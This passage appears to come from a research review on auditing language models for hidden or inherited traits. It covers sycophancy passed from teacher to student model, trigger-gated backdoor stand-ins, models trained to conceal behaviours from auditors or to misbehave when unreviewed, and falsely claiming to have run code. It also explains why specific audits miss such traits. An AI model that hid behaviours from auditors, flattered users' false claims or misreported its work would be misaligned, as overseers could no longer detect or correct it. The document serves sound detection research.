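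These rates also depend on what the auditors knew. They learned from Petri's instructions that the model had a planted preference, but not what its subject was. In about a quarter of sessions, they reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. Talaei and colleagues therefore counted how often the auditors reported the same preference in separate sessions, instead of accepting any single finding. They report no sessions with a model without a planted preference, so the false-alarm rate for such a model is unknown.

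Distill to Detect needs less than STIFLE, since the auditor requires only the base model and the suspected model's token probabilities. But it does not connect the preference it finds to a teacher. Attaching the cartridge to a control student instead of the base model could help, because the cartridge would mainly have to learn what the teacher's preference added. Talaei and colleagues did not test that version.

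## Traits nobody knew to look for: sycophancy that four audits missed

The methods for recovering an unnamed preference worked on preferences that one word can express, such as "owl" or "Fanta". Sycophancy is harder to recognize because it may appear only when a user says something false. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) studied both kinds of trait and concluded that which audits can detect a trait depends on which part of the network carries it from teacher to student.

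Madl divides a model into two parts. The *body* computes the activations, and the *output layer* turns them into a score for every possible next token. A part is the *carrier* of a trait if removing or replacing it stops the transfer but leaves the student's openly trained behavior intact. Madl found three different situations:

| Trait | Carrier | Check before training | Scan of the finished student |
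|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition in a small network | Body | Predicts transfer | Not applicable |
| Preference for a single word | Output layer | Unreliable | Finds the word |
| Conditional sycophancy | Body | Too weak to use | Raises an alarm but doesn't name the trait |

### A check that works in a small network

The first experiment uses the kind of digit-classifying network that Kitkana and Arora studied, in which the student learns only from the teacher's meaningless extra outputs. Madl wanted to predict, before training the student, how well it would classify digits.

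The prediction uses a number called *coverage*. Let d₀ be the student's first training step, and let u be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it learned to classify digits. Then

coverage = cos(d₀, u).

In the earlier toy model, the teacher changed only the weight a, so u is (1, 0), while the student's first step raised a and b equally, along (1, 1). Coverage was about 0.71, and the student ended halfway to the teacher's preference. If the numbers had depended on a + 3b instead of a + b, the first step would have pointed along (1, 3), coverage would have been 0.32, and the student would have acquired only a tenth of the preference.

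Madl tried 54 kinds of noise and found a rank correlation of about 0.95 between coverage and the student's later accuracy. The size of the first step was not a useful predictor, with a correlation of −0.36. Madl then predicted accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students, and the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Madl had expected one of the five, noise with only fine detail, to transmit little, but coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%.

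A developer could use such a check to reject a dataset without knowing what trait it transmits. But the check requires the teacher's weights from before and after the teacher's training. The theory behind the check becomes less accurate as that training gets longer, which is a problem for real language models.

### Preferences for a single word

In the second situation, the teacher is a language model that favors one word, such as "seven" or a brand name. Madl excluded that word from what the student learned to predict. The student's probability of writing it after neutral prompts still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50% for Pythia-410M and 60% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The average across ten brand names was 40%.

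This happens because the output layer has a direction for every token, and related tokens have similar directions. Suppose the direction for "eight" is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "seven" is (0.6, 0.8). Training that shifts the activations by (0.8, 0.6) raises the score of "eight" by 1 and the score of "seven" by 0.96. A student that learns the teacher's raised probabilities for "six", "eight" and "nine" therefore learns to favor "seven" too.

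Madl confirmed this by removing the overlap between the favored word's direction and those of its neighbors. The word's probability fell from about 50% to below 0.1%, and the model otherwise worked as before. Removing its overlap with random directions instead had no effect.

This kind of transfer doesn't require a shared base, because separately trained models represent related words in similar ways. Students built on RedPajama-3B, which was pretrained separately, acquired a Pythia teacher's favorite words as strongly as students built on Pythia did. Unlike in the owl experiment, the training data here still contained the neighboring words, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In a test closer to the owl experiment, Madl used number sequences and a favorite digit, and the digit's probability rose to only about 1.7%. Overlap between words therefore probably doesn't explain most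 of the owl effect.

Coverage is an unreliable check for these preferences. Madl tested 50 words per model, chosen regardless of how much they overlap with others. Coverage separated the words that transferred from the rest quite well in Pythia-1B but no better than chance in the Qwen model. Even with the Pythia result, the check isn't safe, because changing a student's base cut coverage from 0.29 to 0.07 without weakening the transfer. A developer who relied on the low score would have wrongly approved the data.

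A scan of the finished student works much better. It compares each token's probability in the student with its probability in a group of control students, then ranks the tokens by how unusual the rise is. Without any information about the trait, the scan ranked the preferred word in the top five for 32 of 32 students, in both model families. In a larger run it did so for 80% of students, and all the misses involved the same word. The scan works because a preference for a word is a raised probability of that word, which the scan measures directly.

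On a real model, much of what the scan finds may be unremarkable. Madl compared the chat version of OLMo-2-1B with its base, and the words that had risen most included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid". These reflect the cautious style the model learns in chat training.

### Sycophancy that depends on the claim

The third trait is a rule about when to agree. Madl's teacher agreed with a user's factual claims whether or not they were true. A student that had merely learned to say yes more often could look sycophantic, so Madl scored students by

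(change in agreement with false claims) − (change in agreement with true claims).

Suppose a student's agreement with false claims rises from 10% to 50%, and its agreement with true claims from 90% to 95%. The score is 40 − 5 = 35 points. If both had risen by 5 points, the score would be 0.

Madl excluded the words that express agreement or correction from the students' training targets. Students built on Gemma-3-1B still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, averaged over three runs. Excluding the neighbors of those words as well lowered this only to 59%. When the trait was a preference for a single word, the same step had cut that word's probability from 49% to 3%.

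Madl then swapped parts between the student and the original model. The student's body with the original output layer was still sycophantic, while the original body with the student's output layer was not, so the body carries the trait. Qwen2.5-3B gave similar results, and so did teachers that contradicted every claim instead of agreeing with it.

These experiments are small, with about 20 test facts. The training prompts also still contained factual claims, so unlike the owl experiment, these experiments don't show transfer from unrelated data.

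### What the four audits searched for

Madl's abstract describes sycophancy as evading four audits in two model families. However, Madl ran all four in both families on a harmless stand-in, a model that grants a restricted request only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Only some of the audits also covered sycophancy. The stand-in is a reasonable substitute because its behavior is also conditional and carried by the body, but that behavior is a different trait.

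The first audit, the check before training, found coverage of about 0.06 for sycophancy, far more than a random direction would give. But coverage stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 whatever data the student trained on, and it didn't show which data would transmit more sycophancy. The teacher's direction carries only a small part of the trait. When Madl removed that direction from the weight changes of trained students, 80–88% of the behavior remained.

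The second audit, the scan for unusual words, flagged the sycophantic student as abnormal but did not identify the sycophancy. No single word expresses "agree with false claims", and weakening the flagged words left the sycophancy unchanged. With the stand-in, the scan found words of compliance but nothing about the trigger, because the neutral test prompts never contained it.

In the third audit, Madl tried to make the stand-in break its rule by granting restricted requests without the trigger. A computer search adjusted a set of numerical values that act like extra text in the prompt. Madl expected a model with a hidden way of complying to comply more easily than clean students. But early in the search, the Gemma model scored only 0.31 on Madl's measure of compliance, while clean students averaged 0.78. The Qwen model scored within the normal range. Training had tied compliance so closely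 to the trigger that a search without the trigger could not reveal the hidden behavior.

The fourth audit was an attempt to block any hidden trait without identifying it, by evening out the output layer so that words overlap less. Tests on single-word preferences showed that this ruined the model's ability to write before it removed the preference. It also changes the wrong part of the network if the behavior is carried by the layers before the output layer.

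Madl also tried to detect sycophancy by comparing students trained at high and low precision. Lower precision, which stores each weight with fewer digits, had cut a word preference in Pythia from 51% to 4%, so the comparison might have exposed other traits. Sycophancy hardly changed, while the control students changed much more and in the opposite direction. The sycophantic student therefore stood out, but not in the way Madl had specified in advance. A reversed version of the test might work, but confirming that would require new students.

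Madl presents these failures as limits of the audits tested and doesn't claim that such traits are undetectable. The tests didn't include activation differences, Diff Mining or Distill to Detect, and STIFLE might also help if the trait passes evenly through many datasets. The larger difficulty is that nobody can tell beforehand which part of the network carries an unknown trait, so an audit may find nothing only because it examined the wrong part.

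### Teaching a model what it may already do

Fine-tuning can also draw out a hidden behavior, and Madl did not try it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small share of the trainable weights change, usually 3–25%. A model that already has the behavior in some narrow context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that doesn't. They compare

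recovered share = score with few weights trained / score with all of them trained.

The test used five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One was sycophantic and endorsed flawed reasoning. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behavior, with 100 answers each, failed to distinguish any of the five from its control, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five.

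With this method, the auditor doesn't have to guess the context but still has to suspect the behavior before writing the examples. The examples don't have to match the behavior exactly. Kane and colleagues used related ones on seven AuditBench models and could still distinguish the models from the original Qwen3-14B. But they had screened 13 models and kept those that showed their planted behavior most clearly, so these were probably easier cases. They have not yet measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm.

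### When every model in the comparison has the trait

Comparing models can't reveal a preference they all share. In the invented train example, the student picked the train 50% of the time and the control student 15%. If the control's teacher had also preferred trains, the control might have reached 50% too, and the estimate of the inherited part would have been zero. If the base model had also started at 50%, the change from the base model would have been zero as well, and an auditor would have had no difference to investigate.

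The same thing happens inside the models. Subtracting one model's activations or weights from another's removes whatever they share, including any trait both inherited. Comparing a student directly with its teacher is the worst way to find inherited traits, because inheritance makes the two more alike.

Shared traits are a realistic problem. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions with unwelcome answers. If a developer used any two of them as the teacher and the control's teacher, this tendency would largely cancel out in the comparison. Kane and colleagues say only that their control models are "believed not to have" the hidden behavior, and most auditors could not claim more than that.

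An auditor can test for sycophancy without comparing the student with another model, by counting how often the student endorses false claims. That would show that the student is sycophantic, though not where the sycophancy came from. A preference between trains and planes can't be tested this way because there is no correct answer to check it against.

Another option is to compare a model with itself. Kane and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B on three behaviors in turn, updating 5% of the trainable weights each time. The recovered share was 0.64 for claiming to have run code that it hadn't, and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. Another group had already searched for prompts that trigger these behaviors and found some for the first but none for the other two. This comparison needs no clean model, but it assumes that the behaviors are about equally easy to learn.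 In the tests with Qwen3-8B, every model had trouble learning to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so in secret.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor samples 300 prompts and the student never shows a certain trait. If the trait appears in a fraction p of answers to prompts of this kind, the chance of seeing it zero times in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

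(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 prompts, the limit p is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A rate just under 1% can still matter, since a student that answers a million such prompts a day could show the trait almost 10,000 times.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes the trait whenever it appears. If the auditor misses half the cases, the limit doubles to 2%. The calculation also assumes 300 different prompts. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 answers but covers only 30 situations.

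Most importantly, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Dubiński and colleagues' student answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained a female name, and never otherwise. If 2% of an auditor's questions contained such a name, the overall rate of French answers would be 0.47%, and about a quarter of 300-question tests would produce none. The auditor could then correctly report a rate below 1% without discovering the rule. If no question contained a female name, adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

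### Testing for many traits at once

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may test for many traits, which creates false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 200 traits that a student did not inherit produces about ten false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10,000.

If the student inherited 4 of the 200 traits and the tests detect all 4, the other 196 would still produce about 10 false alarms, so roughly 70% of the reported traits would be wrong. A simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to 0.025% but makes real traits harder to confirm. With 300 answers each from a student and its control, both showing the trait in about 10% of answers, the gap needed for significance grows from about 5 percentage points to about 9.

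It is often better to retest the first round's positive results with new questions before accepting them. If each audit produces ten false alarms, a second test at the 5% level would leave only about one for every two audits. But new questions alone can't remove differences that come from the training run. When Tang and Yen retrained the same students with new seeds, 5 of 12 comparisons were significant. If other traits varied as much, 200 tests would produce about 80 false alarms instead of ten, so the second round should also use newly trained students.

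Madl's scan runs many more tests, one for each of about 50,000 tokens. At a 5% significance level per token, it would flag about 2,500 tokens in every clean student. Madl instead recorded the most unusual token in each of 30 control students and set the threshold so that few of these tokens would exceed it. The false-alarm rate was then 6.7% per student, close to the intended 5%. This method needs 30 control students, which is practical for small models but not for a commercial one.

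Running an automated auditor many times can also produce false alarms. In tests by Talaei and colleagues, a quarter of sessions wrongly reported a preference about nuclear energy. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 30 independent sessions will make the same error is more than 99.9%.

### How often auditors find planted behaviors

AuditBench gives the best available figures for searches in which the auditor isn't told what to find. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of these tool sets. In three of the cases shown, a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the tool.

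| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Investigator's side supplies the start of the target's answer, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering vector meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

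The investigator needed the helper because it rarely used the tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without the helper, the investigator never tried the tool. Some tools hindered the investigator. For example, a model steered toward honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads.

Whether an audit finds a trait can depend heavily on the tool it uses. One behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it. When the target model had to write the user's messages, it generated fictional users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession.

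Success depended just as much on how the model had learned the behavior. Half of the targets learned it from documents describing it, and half from chats in which a Claude model acted it out. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, either by showing them discreet answers or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on chat-trained models with the stricter kind. On that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The chat-trained models more closely resemble students that inherit a preference, since they learned from another model's answers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that concealment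 can transfer more slowly than the behavior it conceals, so a student may reveal a behavior that its teacher hides.

Because of how runs were scored, these success rates overstate how well the investigator would do in practice. The investigator made ten guesses after each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. A real auditor would have to work out which of the ten to believe. Every target had a planted behavior, so the benchmark also doesn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

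The scoring may be too strict in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the base model's existing quirks, so an investigator could find one, describe it correctly, and still fail because nobody had planted it. If the aim were to find any unwanted trait, that would count as a success.

### Records of model and data origins

Because developers may learn so little from the finished student, Madl recommends that they focus more on the teacher, the training data and the training objective. If someone discovers years later that a teacher was sycophantic, a developer with records of where all three came from can identify every student that learned from it and test those first, though the records alone can't be used to detect the trait.

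A useful record has to cover more than the authors of the training text, because models that judge, select or paraphrase data can influence a student's preferences too. The record should therefore include:

- the exact version of every model that wrote, rewrote, selected or scored the data, and of the base model
- the prompts those models received, since the owl-loving teacher got its preference entirely from a prompt
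- the data before and after filtering
- the training settings and some intermediate versions of the student

The prompts and data matter most for building a control student. Keeping the teacher's outputs also protects against losing access to the teacher, because a company may withdraw a commercial model long before anyone suspects a problem. Anthropic's system cards fall far short of such a record because they don't name the models behind their synthetic data. The Olmo 3 release comes much closer because it includes data and checkpoints.

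Neither a lineage test nor a complete record shows that a trait passed from one model to another. The record also can't list a trait that nobody has noticed in the teacher.

Records can also be wrong or incomplete, and lineage tests can fill only some of the gaps. Public web text is a particular problem because the chatbot output in it is usually unlabeled. A developer who trains on this text, or starts from a base model another company trained on it, can record where the text was collected but often not which models wrote it.
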